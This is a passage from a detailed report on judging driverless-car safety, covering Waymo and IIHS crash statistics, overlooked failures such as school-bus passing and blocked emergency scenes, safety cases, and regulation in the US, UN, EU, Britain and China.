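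| Crash type in the IIHS study | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate divided by the human rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Hit the car in front | 2 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Side impact or angled collision | 23 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| Cyclist | 3 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

For cyclists, the data are consistent with both a crash rate 62% below the human rate and one nearly four times the human rate. Waymo's larger dataset is more informative. It contains 9 injury crashes with cyclists and 7 with pedestrians, where human drivers would have had about 65 and 93. The largest difference in absolute numbers is in crashes between vehicles at intersections, the category closest to the left turn, with 15 injury crashes instead of 404. Rear-end injury crashes were only 48% lower, at 88 instead of 169, and make up about half of Waymo's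 injury crashes.

Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) calls the IIHS study independent and some of the strongest evidence yet. The researchers are independent of Waymo, but the mileage and the accounts of the crashes came from the company. Waymo said in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) that the study validated the company's earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles, which had found 79% fewer injury crashes. The two analyses draw on many of the same crash reports, so an error in those reports would affect both, and their agreement mainly supports the method of comparison.

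### Fatal crashes and other operators

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes involving any company's highly automated vehicles in the federal data from July 2021 to December 2024. For Waymo, this is weak evidence of a lower fatal crash rate than that of human drivers. Human drivers in the same cities were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, so a fleet with the same rate would have had a 33% chance of covering Waymo's 50 million miles without one.

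At that human rate, about 136 million miles without a fatal crash would show that a fleet is no worse than human drivers. This is half of Kalra and Paddock's figure, because they counted deaths across the whole country, while the IIHS study counts every vehicle involved in a fatal crash in four urban areas. Waymo has now driven twice the 136 million miles, but it doesn't report fatal crashes separately and says it still lacks the mileage for a statistically significant result.

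Waymo's published rates imply about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix. The record would already suggest a lower fatality rate than the IIHS human benchmark only if no more than one of these crashes was fatal. The count may be incomplete, since Waymo classifies a crash as "unknown" when it can't obtain the police report in time.

Much less is known about other operators. The IIHS researchers counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise, the former General Motors robotaxi company, 10 for Zoox and 10 for all others. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that without mileage data, nobody can tell how often these companies' cars crash. Waymo's low crash rate is not evidence of how safe a competitor with different sensors, software and roads is.

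Two of the most serious crashes involved other companies. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, before federal reporting began. In 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and Cruise stopped driverless operation that October. It later entered into a consent order with NHTSA for failing to report the crash fully. Every crash rate depends on companies' own reports, so the Cruise case is a good reason for regulators to check those reports against police and hospital records.

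### Are the roads and drivers comparable?

Waymo drives where its customers want to go, and crash rates vary widely within a city. The IIHS study compares Waymo's cars with human drivers across each whole urban area. In San Francisco, that area includes Oakland and other surrounding places, although the driverless cars drove mostly in the city itself. Waymo instead gives more weight to human crashes in the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes, which NHTSA estimates are 32% of all injury crashes.

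These choices have a large effect on the benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes multiplies a rate by only about 1.5, so most of the gap must come from other differences, probably mainly the weighting by district. Comparing Waymo's own injury rate in San Francisco, 0.67, with the IIHS benchmark would cut the reduction from 90% to 47%. This comparison is unfair to Waymo because the 0.67 includes minor injuries, which the IIHS researchers also left out of Waymo's count. Still, it suggests that the existence of a reduction is much more certain than its exact size.

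Neither analysis fully matches the driving conditions of the two groups. Almost half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo's cars also did much more of their driving on slow streets, this would explain part of the drop in serious injuries. On the other hand, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers, so Waymo's cars may have done a larger share of their driving at night. Nobody has mileage broken down by speed limit or time of day for both groups, so researchers cannot correct for either.

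The average human crash rate includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. It is the right baseline for deciding whether Waymo's service has reduced crashes, since such people do drive, but it is too lenient as a standard for good driving. Teoh and colleagues caution that a lower crash rate than humans' does not make a system "safe". Human drivers also use older cars on average. To account for this, the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the overall population and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference.

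Waymo also has an advantage in injury comparisons because its cars often drive with nobody inside. Of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved empty cars, and 81% of those caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes involving occupied cars. If the empty cars' crashes had caused injuries as often as the others, the 81% reduction in injury crashes would shrink to roughly 74%. Waymo says that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by a similar amount.

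### How much depends on judging the reports?

The IIHS result depends on subjective judgments about which crashes a person would have reported. If the researchers had counted only those a person would definitely have reported, Waymo would have had 25 crashes, 88% fewer per mile than human drivers. Counting all 372 of its driverless crashes, most of them trivial, would have put its rate 83% above the human rate.

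For the two rates to be equal, about 203 of the 372 crashes would have to be reportable, more than three times as many as the researchers found. An error that large is unlikely. As a check, they searched the reports from all companies for signs of police involvement. These signs appeared in 68% of the crashes they had judged reportable and in 16% of those they had judged too minor. But some companies had redacted entire accounts, and reading hundreds of accounts by hand will become impractical as fleets grow.

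Both analyses count crashes regardless of fault, which avoids relying on a company's view of who was to blame. Teoh and colleagues also estimated who contributed most to each crash. In Waymo's 64 crashes, they judged that it was the driverless car in 5 and possibly in 5 more. The main contributor isn't necessarily the vehicle that hit the other. Among 53 rear-end crashes across all companies, the automated vehicle struck the car in front in 3 but was, or may have been, the main contributor in 7. So in at least 4 crashes, it may have been mainly responsible even though another vehicle hit the one ahead, for example because it braked without good reason.

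Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed. This keeps its data comparable with police databases, which also omit vehicles that weren't hit. If a driverless car pulled out of a side road and another driver swerved into a parked van to avoid it, the crash would not count against Waymo, or against a human driver who did the same.

### Do old miles count for new software?

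Waymo pools the miles driven by every software version it has used without a human driver. About 50 million of the 271 million miles had been driven by the end of 2024, so more than four fifths are more recent. The pooled data show whether the service has reduced crashes so far, but they are weaker evidence about any version Waymo releases next.

Retraining can break behaviour that used to work, as it did in Guan and Li's experiment. A company would rerun its old scenarios before a release, but those scenarios may not include rare failures.

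Strictly speaking, the zero-failure limit of 3/n starts again with every software version, because n counts only the miles driven by that version. How much this matters depends on how common the crash is. Waymo had driven over 220 million miles by March 2026, according to Quartz (2026), so its fleet now covers roughly 50 million miles in three months. At the current crash rate, that distance produces about 34 injury crashes, enough to measure a new version's injury crash rate to within about a third. It would also quickly show if a new version was as dangerous as the average human driver. Fifty million miles are far too few to measure the rate of fatal crashes, and a company may well replace the software again before it has driven enough.

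The yearly results in the IIHS study show how hard it is to detect smaller changes. Waymo's crash rate fell by about a third, from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. With 16 crashes in 2023 and 47 in 2024, the drop could still be due to chance.

Changes in vehicles and roads raise the same problem. In July 2026, Waymo was testing its sixth-generation system in a new car, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist on board, and preparing for driverless operation in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. The published comparison covers five established areas and excludes motorways. Earlier miles are still evidence that the company's testing process has produced safe versions before, but they should count for less the more the new version, vehicle or city differs from the old ones. A company can limit the risk by releasing each version to a small part of its fleet first.

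### Failures that crash rates miss

A driverless car can break an important safety rule many times without hitting anyone. In late 2025, Waymo recalled its software after its cars had driven past school buses that were stopped for children. The Austin school district reported further cases after the company had updated the software. Waymo's cars have also made mistakes in construction zones. A software recall usually means that the company installs a corrected version, so after each recall it is unclear how much the earlier miles still count as evidence of the new version's safety.

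A made-up example shows why the crash rate would not reveal the school-bus problem. Suppose that a car meets a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles, illegally passes 1% of the buses it meets, and hits a child in one of every 1,000 illegal passes. Over 271 million miles, the fleet would illegally pass about 271 buses, which parents and regulators would not accept, but there would be a 76% chance that it had hit no children.

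The IIHS study mentions a related crash that did occur, in which a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of NHTSA, has opened an investigation. The crash appears in the statistics only as one more injury crash, but investigators can establish how fast the car was going, when it detected the child and whether a careful driver would already have slowed down.

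Crash statistics can miss the harm caused by cars that stop and block traffic. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped at intersections. Waymo said later that its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation, and that a surge in requests caused delays. Waymo cars got stuck again on 4 July 2026. If another driver hits a stranded car, the crash counts in Waymo's statistics, but an hour of blocked traffic does not. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that blocked intersections and delayed emergency vehicles rarely appear in federal crash data, which some safety advocates consider incomplete.

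The power cut also undermines the assumption that failures are independent. Hundreds of cars that share software and remote staff can all fail within minutes, whereas human drivers make their mistakes separately. If a fleet has never been through a citywide power cut, its ordinary miles, however many, provide no direct evidence of how it would perform in one.

These failures and the low crash rates both come from a complete service, which includes sensors, maps, several learned components, a separate check on trajectories and people who answer the cars' requests for help. Neither is therefore evidence for or against reinforcement learning in particular. Measuring the learned policy's contribution would require a comparison in which only the policy changed.

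Regulators could measure such failures per opportunity instead of per mile. For school buses, a company would report how many stopped buses its cars encountered and how many they passed illegally. To support a claim that its violation rate is below one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 encounters without a violation, the same number as for the simulated left turn. At one encounter every 10,000 miles, that would take 300 million miles, so staged tests with real buses would have to provide much of the evidence. For stranded cars, a more useful measure would be the total time they block a lane, with the worst day reported separately from the average.

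## Building a safety case and meeting regulators' tests

Filter calculations, simulated turns and crash records each provide some of the evidence on whether a vehicle is safe. A safety case combines this evidence into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers start with a claim and divide it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to test. They then attach evidence to each one and explain why the smaller claims together support the larger one, which test results alone don't show.

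ITS America (2025), an association for the transport technology industry, has suggested information that American regulators could ask for, including a description of the sensors and software, a detailed account of how the vehicle brakes, turns and merges, and its abilities in normal driving and in avoiding crashes. A developer can write most of this from its design documents, but the safety argument is harder to write.

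### One claim, taken apart

The claim "the vehicle turns left safely at intersections without signals" can't be tested because it doesn't specify how safely or at which intersections. A testable version might be that at unsignalled T-intersections with a 50 km/h speed limit, in daylight, on dry or wet roads, the vehicle collides in no more than one in 100,000 left turns. At that maximum rate, a taxi that makes 20 such turns a day would have a collision about once in 14 years.

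That limit equals ten collisions per million turns. Engineers can divide it among the ways in which a turn can go wrong, here with made-up shares:

| Smaller claim | Collisions allowed per million turns | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle turns only in the stated conditions | 1 | Tests at dusk, in fog and in heavy rain | It notices when conditions change |
| It detects or allows for everyone who could be in its path | 4 | Detections compared with hand-labelled recordings | The recordings include the hard cases |
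| The filter and the policy avoid those people and vehicles | 4 | Safety probabilities and simulated turns | Others behave as in the traffic model |
| The brakes and steering do what the software commands | 1 | Track tests with deliberate faults | The fleet's brakes and tyres are as good as the tested ones |

Adding the shares is valid even if the failures tend to happen together, because the chance of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the separate chances. Multiplying the chances is riskier because it assumes that the failures are independent. Suppose the camera misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and so does the lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss one pedestrian in a million. But if the lidar misses one in ten of the pedestrians the camera misses, perhaps because of heavy rain, both miss one pedestrian in 10,000.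 A safety case that assumed independence would understate this risk by a factor of 100.

The published left-turn results would not support the claim about the filter and the policy. The filter's threshold of 0.9999 permits 100 failures per million turns, 25 times the table's share of 4 per million. The 10,000 runs without a collision support only an upper limit of about 300 per million. Engineers could support a limit of 4 per million with about 750,000 collision-free runs. A simulator can produce that many, but every run would depend on the same traffic model.

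That model is the weakest part of this case. Suppose the ego vehicle pulls out in front of one approaching car in each turn, and that a driver who speeds up in response causes a collision one time in five. To keep collisions below 4 per million turns, no more than one driver in 50,000 may speed up. To support that figure with 95% confidence, engineers would need to observe about 150,000 encounters without seeing a driver speed up. Cameras at a few busy junctions could record that many, but only of drivers encountering other people. Drivers may treat an empty car differently if they expect it to give way.

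Before release, the developer can test the brakes on a track and check the detections using recordings, but it is much harder to establish how the public will respond to the vehicle. The developer can make the claim depend less on assumptions about other drivers by having the filter wait for gaps that are safe even if the approaching driver speeds up, though this means longer waits. It can also start at a few junctions with a specialist on board and measure how drivers respond.

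### Watching the assumptions after release

After release, the developer should keep measuring whatever the safety case assumed. A safety performance indicator is a measurement tied to a claim, with a threshold beyond which the evidence no longer supports the claim. For the left turn, one indicator would be the number of approaching drivers who speed up when the ego vehicle pulls out.

A fleet of 1,000 taxis, each making 20 turns a day, makes 200,000 turns in ten days. If the assumption holds, the fleet should encounter at most about four such drivers on average in that time. The chance of encountering ten or more would be less than 1%, so a count that high should prompt a review even if nobody has crashed.

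General indicators are easier to collect but harder to interpret. In October 2026, the European Commission presented a study of two such indicators to a United Nations working group, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulation. The study used recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Following distance scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, which means that a randomly chosen crash looks more dangerous by this measure than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832.

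That is useful for spotting trends across a fleet, but not for identifying individual dangers. An indicator with this score might catch 80% of crashes and flag 20% of normal stretches. If one stretch in 100,000 contains a crash, it would raise about 25,000 false alarms for every crash it caught.

### Three standards and a network without readable rules

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires developers to produce a safety case for the whole vehicle, including its maintenance and the people who operate it, and to have it independently assessed. It also lists topics that developers must address or justify leaving out. It does not set a maximum crash rate or prescribe a driving test, so two developers can comply while aiming for different levels of risk.

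UL 4600 requires a developer to argue that its tests represent the roads where the vehicle will drive. An engineer can read a hand-written rule and work out what the vehicle will do between two tested cases. A neural network has no such rule to read, so the developer needs far more tests and a reason to believe that nothing unusual happens between them.

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers harm that occurs without a malfunction. A car that works as designed may still misjudge a pedestrian who hesitates. The standard calls this kind of weakness a "functional insufficiency" and calls the circumstances that expose it "triggering conditions". Developers search for these conditions, reduce the risk from those they find, and argue that the risk from those they haven't found is acceptably low.

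A neural network is harder to fix than a hand-written rule. If a time-to-collision rule fails because an approaching driver speeds up, an engineer can trace the crash to the assumption that cars hold their speed and change that assumption for every such case. A network has no single line to correct, and retraining can make it fail in situations it used to handle, as happened in Guan and Li's experiment, so the developer has to repeat its checks after each retraining.

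ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for machine learning in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, a provisional document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It covers safety requirements for the learned component, management of training data, testing, and monitoring in use.

This approach suits a network trained to recognise pedestrians in labelled images. A reinforcement learning policy has no fixed dataset, because the experience it learns from depends on what it does during training. The developer should therefore document the simulator, the mix of scenarios and the reward as carefully as it would a dataset, and record every change to them. The policy that learned to drive around red lights did so because the stop line in the simulator was too short, and a larger set of scenarios would have contained the same error.

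A developer can make its safety argument much simpler by relying on a filter with readable rules and showing that it blocks unsafe actions, whatever the network proposes. This doesn't help if the filter gets its list of road users from the same faulty detector as the network, and it is harder to do with an end-to-end system that produces no such list. Japan raised related concerns in the United Nations group in October 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, its paper says it is hard to understand how end-to-end systems reach decisions, to reproduce their behaviour and to find the cause of an accident. Japan proposes that the group agree on the problems before considering any changes to the rules.

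### Who approves the vehicle

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. NHTSA writes the standards, investigates vehicles and uses recalls to deal with unsafe ones (Congressional Research Service, 2026). No federal standard yet covers how an automated system drives, so the company decides what evidence is enough, and NHTSA usually judges the vehicle after it is on the road.

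NHTSA announced on 10 March 2026 that it would develop performance requirements. According to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), the law requires these to be practicable and stated in objective terms, with tests that let a manufacturer make sure its vehicle complies. Sidley's *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) quotes the July plan, under which the agency will identify "behavioral competencies", test each one, and choose measures to predict and track the associated safety outcomes. Turning left across traffic would be an obvious competency to include.

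NHTSA is still preparing an advance notice, which asks for comments before the agency proposes a rule, according to Fischer (2026) in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wants to finish the rulemaking before President Trump's term ends, according to Stillman in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*. The law firm Sidley considers that far from certain. NHTSA has withdrawn AV STEP, a voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles that it proposed in January 2025. It is also drafting new voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases, and is taking comments until 31 July 2027.

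NHTSA judges a vehicle in advance if the manufacturer wants an exemption from an existing standard. On 30 July 2026, it cleared Amazon's Zoox to charge for rides in cars without a steering wheel, subject to state and local approval. Peter Kurdock of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objected that there was "no data behind the promises" (ABC News, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*, 2026). NHTSA can now attach operating terms to an exemption and revise them as the system develops, which gives it continuing control that it lacks over robotaxis that meet all existing standards.

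California also requires permits. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may test or deploy driverless cars, and the Public Utilities Commission regulates passenger service. The DMV's permit rules have long required a company to certify that it has tested its vehicles and considers them safe. The DMV can suspend a permit, as it did with Cruise in 2023.

Elsewhere, countries usually use type approval, in which an authority must approve a vehicle model before the manufacturer may sell it. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted Regulation 185 for automated driving systems, along with a parallel Global Technical Regulation. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. New UN regulations normally take effect about six months after adoption,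 so Regulation 185 would take effect in early 2027.

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), written shortly before the vote, explains how the two texts differ. Regulation 185 binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. The parallel text is a template for countries such as the United States and China, which decide separately whether to adopt it. The United States voted in favour, which obliges it to consider the text but not to make it law.

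Both texts require the manufacturer to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The evidence consists of a safety case, an audited safety management system, and results from simulation, tracks and roads. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report significant safety events. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the drafting group said the texts rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

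In September 2026, Britain pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no provision for assessing them. Two national authorities might therefore check the same requirement differently, and a company could get its vehicle approved by the more lenient one and sell it in both countries. A new UN workshop on applying the rules held its first meeting in October.

The European Union already has a similar procedure under Regulation 2022/1426, which requires documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant traffic scenarios throughout its lifetime. A national authority examines the manufacturer's safety concept, safety management and test results, and its approval is valid across the Union. Inside Global Tech expected the EU to incorporate the UN regulation into its own rules soon after adoption.

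Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary decides whether to authorise a vehicle as self-driving. The vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally, and a named company takes responsibility for how it drives. The government must publish safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Much of the detail depends on further regulations, and in June 2025 the government said it planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

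China's government published its mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026, and it applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The industry ministry decides which models may go on sale. When a driverless vehicle can't continue, the standard requires it to switch on its hazard lights and stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how severe the failure is.

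The regimes also treat simulation and software updates differently:

| Regime | How virtual tests count | What a software update requires |
|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | No federal driving standard requires them yet | No advance approval, but a recall if there is a safety defect |
| California | The company can use them in its own validation, alongside road tests | A permit amendment before the vehicle takes on new types of road, higher speeds or new areas |
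| UN Regulation 185 | They count if the manufacturer shows that its simulation tools are credible | An audited update process, and a return to the authority if the change affects the approval |
| European Union | They count if they meet the criteria for virtual tools | Largely the same as under the UN regulation |
| Britain | Further regulations can set the rules | The transport secretary can vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation |
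| China | A pilot scheme started in 2023 uses them together with track and road tests | Government approval before a company adds or changes automated driving functions |

The UN texts require evidence that the simulator itself is suitable for testing. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that authorities would judge whether a test environment is suitable and could demand demonstrations, audits or more tests. An amendment proposed in June, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. For a reinforcement learning policy, this documentation should state which simulator was used to train the policy and which kinds of driver behaviour the test simulator cannot produce. The authority can then tell whether the tests merely repeat the traffic used in training.

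Updates are a harder problem, because updating a learned policy means retraining it. Under a document on AI in vehicle safety, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a retrained system counts as a new version that must be validated and assessed again. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed auditing how a company manages its data, training, testing and changes, so that the company would not need a new approval for each model update. Companies have a good reason to want this, since a slow approval can delay a safety fix, but a well-run process can still produce a worse policy. A reasonable compromise would be to audit the process and require every version to pass a fixed set of earlier tests before a gradual release.

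The United States leaves most of this checking to the company. NHTSA has opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's 2025 school-bus recall worked, because most of the incidents happened after the fix, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

### Driverless cars at emergency scenes

On 8 July 2026, Morrison wrote to the developers of driverless systems about what he called a clear pattern of interference with police and other first responders. He said vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones (NHTSA, 2026). He told developers to focus their resources on the problem immediately and announced meetings by the end of the month. The letter names no company, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene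 responses* (2026) describes Waymo as the obvious target.

Morrison called the failure a "functional insufficiency", the term used in ISO 21448, and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". A developer cannot keep emergencies out of the operational design domain, because a fire engine may arrive while the ego vehicle is already waiting to turn left. The safety case for the left turn must therefore also claim that the vehicle recognises an emergency and leaves room for it. A reward for finishing the turn without a collision does not train the policy to do this, because the vehicle can block an ambulance without hitting anyone.

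The letter set no measurable target, such as how far away a vehicle must stop or how quickly it must clear a lane. NHTSA can still order a recall if it finds a safety defect, but developers can't tell from the letter when they have done enough.

California has more specific rules. Since 1 July 2026, companies with driverless cars must have a person answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds. Within two minutes of an electronic notice from officials to clear an area, they must direct their cars to leave or avoid it. On 30 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 1246, most of which takes effect in July 2028. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) reports that the bill requires companies to send technicians who can move or tow a stranded car, keep records of how quickly they respond, and have enough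 remote support for the largest number of cars that may need it at once.

The law also introduces fines of up to $10,000 per vehicle, but only if a car blocks first responders for more than 30 minutes, and much shorter delays can be fatal. The published response times may therefore put more pressure on companies than the fines do, provided the DMV's quarterly summaries include the worst cases as well as the averages.

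San Francisco wants companies to prove their performance before they expand. Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to California's transportation secretary a few weeks after NHTSA's letter, citing the December 2025 power cut and the 4 July gridlock, when stuck Waymo cars trapped shuttle buses. News Anyway reports that he proposed that operators show they can quickly clear disabled vehicles from traffic lanes, reroute cars during emergencies, share live operating data with local agencies, and handle surges in traffic and demand. Waymo replied that its cars had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events and that it would keep working with city agencies.

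These are sensible things to test, but each would need a numerical requirement. Suppose a power cut makes 800 cars request help at once, each request takes two minutes, and 40 staff are on duty. The last car would wait about 40 minutes. With 200 staff, it would wait about 8. A city could require that 95% of cars clear their lane within 10 minutes. A company could test this by sending simulated requests to its real staff, which would reveal a staff shortage that ordinary driving would not.

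Lurie wrote to the state because he has little legal power to set such standards, even in his own city. Cities deal with the blocked streets, but states license the cars and the federal government sets vehicle safety standards. He also supports a federal bill that Representative Kevin Mullin introduced on 3 August. It would require emergency guides for responders, a 24-hour hotline, and a final NHTSA rule within two years on how vehicles must support emergency work. Legal 500 considers the bill unlikely to advance in this Congress.

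### Fixed tests or case-by-case argument

NHTSA's planned competencies and the UN regulation reflect different ideas of how to judge a vehicle. Morrison told Stillman that a manufacturer should "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies. A published test with a clear result gives developers that certainty, applies equally to small and large companies, and lets outsiders repeat the measurement. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* claims that the competencies will be the world's first performance standards able to meet American law's strict requirement for objectivity.

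Manufacturers also design for the test they know. In 2016, IIHS crash-tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had all earned a good rating in the same test on the driver's side, and only one did equally well. Several manufacturers had put more effort into the driver's side, which IIHS already tested. Designing for a known test is even easier with a learned policy, since a developer can add the published cases to the simulator and train until the policy passes them all.

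Regulators could publish the range of situations and draw test cases from it at random. To show a failure rate below 1%, the vehicle might have to pass 300 random left turns in a row. But a vehicle that fails one turn in 1,000, a tenth of the allowed rate, would still have a 26% chance of failing this test, which conflicts with the certainty that Morrison promised.

A standard could instead require the vehicle to pass at every speed and gap within a range and let NHTSA choose which ones to check. The requirement would be objective, and memorising a few cases wouldn't help. Nobody can test every combination, however, so a manufacturer using a neural network could never be completely certain that its vehicle complied, and would have to certify it based on extensive testing and reasonable care. That uncertainty seems acceptable in exchange for a test that is much harder to train for.

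The main argument for safety cases is that they can cover dangers and designs that the rules' writers didn't foresee. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, who leads research on safe autonomy there, welcomed the UN regulation as technology neutral. A company with a safety filter and a company with an end-to-end network can each argue from its own design. A safety case also exposes assumptions that a pass/fail test leaves unstated, such as how other drivers respond to an empty car.

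But the developer writes the argument and chooses the evidence, and a weak point can go unnoticed in a long document. A British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that its safety case had missed the danger and that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. Assessing a driverless car is harder. If city driving requires 100 claims like the one about the left turn, each divided into four, the assessor has 400 sets of evidence to check, many of them from simulators that only the developer can run.

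Independent engineers can find such weak points only if they can see the argument. Companies have legitimate reasons to keep software and some test data secret, but regulators should publish the claims, the main assumptions and the indicators that would show an assumption to be wrong. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* makes the related point that the rules are the start of a changing framework, not the definitive validation of the technology.

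Safety cases and regulators' tests work best on different parts of the problem. Every city vehicle has to turn across traffic, stop for school buses and make way for ambulances, so regulators can set tests for these tasks and refuse any vehicle that fails, however good its safety case. Streetsblog USA's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026) argues that federal tests should also cover what a vehicle does when its confidence drops and what a remote helper may authorise. Regulators can test much of this too, for example by staging a scene in which an officer's signals contradict the traffic light and measuring how long the car takes to respond or ask for help.

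A safety case is better suited to questions that depend on the particular system, such as whether the filter shares its sensors with the policy or whether the test simulator can produce an inattentive driver. The assessor should be able to choose some of the tests after reading the case. For the left turn, the assessor might put a test driver in the approaching car and have them speed up as the ego vehicle pulls out, without warning the developer.
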